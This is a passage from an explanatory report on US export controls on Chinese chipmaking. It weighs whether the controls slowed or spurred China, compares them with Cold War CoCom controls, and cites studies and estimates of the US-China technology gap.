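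*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) finds that partial damage to China's chip industry would lower US real income, while comprehensive damage would raise it by moving production and improving the US terms of trade. This need not contradict Yoon and colleagues' warning against too much strictness, because the two models measure different things. A policy could raise American incomes and also speed up Chinese innovation.

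These models can't show whether actual US policy is too strict or too loose. That would require an estimate of how strongly Chinese investment responds to each further restriction. The size of that response is unknown, which also makes the acceleration claim hard to test.

### Is the gap to the leaders narrowing?

In manufacturing, SMIC has not gained on TSMC since the Mate 60 Pro, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to more than double in 2027. CNBC reported in November 2026 that tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American AI models through 2027, according to Tao. CNBC gave American efforts to limit distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as a second reason.

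This matters because the policy was meant to preserve a US lead. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes US actions since 2018 as focused on sustaining that lead in advanced chips and the AI that depends on them.

The gap has narrowed in some areas. Bernstein estimates that Huawei's phone processors have gained about a year on Apple's. Huawei developed LogicFolding because it couldn't get denser chips, so the sanctions are partly responsible for that improvement, although AMD, which was not under sanctions, was stacking dies before Huawei. Castro points to Chinese AI models, which were downloaded more than those of any other country in the year after DeepSeek released R1. But leading Chinese models still depend mostly on Nvidia chips for training, so their success is weak evidence of progress in Chinese chipmaking.

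The strongest objection is that the size of the gap may be the wrong thing to measure. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, points out that the Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology from the 1970s and was still a dangerous military rival. A country can do a great deal with chips that are merely good enough, and for many weapons a 7 nm chip is more than sufficient. This supports the conclusion that the controls achieved less than US officials hoped. But they would have backfired only if China were closer to the leaders than it would have been without them, and in chipmaking it almost certainly isn't.

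### Delay now, a stronger rival later

Some critics accept that the controls are slowing China today but expect them to strengthen it in the long run. Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, expected only a limited, short-run effect on the technology gap, because sanctions always leak and push their targets to find substitutes. Branstetter does not oppose the sanctions but calls them insufficient, and recommends admitting far more foreign engineers to the United States. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

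Supporters of the controls can agree with most of this. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls raise China's costs and slow its progress, and treats the time gained as the point of the policy. The two sides differ mainly over how much a few years matter. They matter a lot if AI is about to change very quickly, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) puts the prospect of self-improving AI at the center of the current debate over controls. They matter much less if the competition lasts for decades, because China will then have time to finish its own supply chain.

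The Cold War is the best historical comparison. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most NATO members ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that agreed on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. A related committee covered China.

CoCom probably delayed the Soviet military, though by how much is hard to say. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology and concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. Mountain had an interest in a high figure, and soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

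The earlier controls also expanded and leaked. American officials began with a narrow list and widened it as they came to believe that manufacturing know-how needed protecting as well as finished products. The current controls have likewise expanded from chips to the machines that make them. The United States added about 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more lost sales to object to.

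CoCom's most famous leak came to light in 1987. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that made quieter submarine propellers. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) puts the value of the tools at only $17 million and makes a case for stricter enforcement, since such a small sale did so much damage. Controls on chipmaking may be less vulnerable to a single sale, because chip factories need hundreds of machines, along with spare parts and foreign engineers to service them. In 2025 American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories.

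The biggest difference between the Soviet Union and China is how well each has used foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb foreign technology or spread it to other industries. Chinese companies are much better at this. SMIC turned foreign DUV machines into a working 7 nm process within a few years, and Huawei built a leading phone business on it. If CoCom delayed the Soviet Union by two to five years, similar controls would probably delay China for less time wherever Chinese engineers have foreign machines to learn from. In EUV they have only a prototype, so the delay there should last longest.
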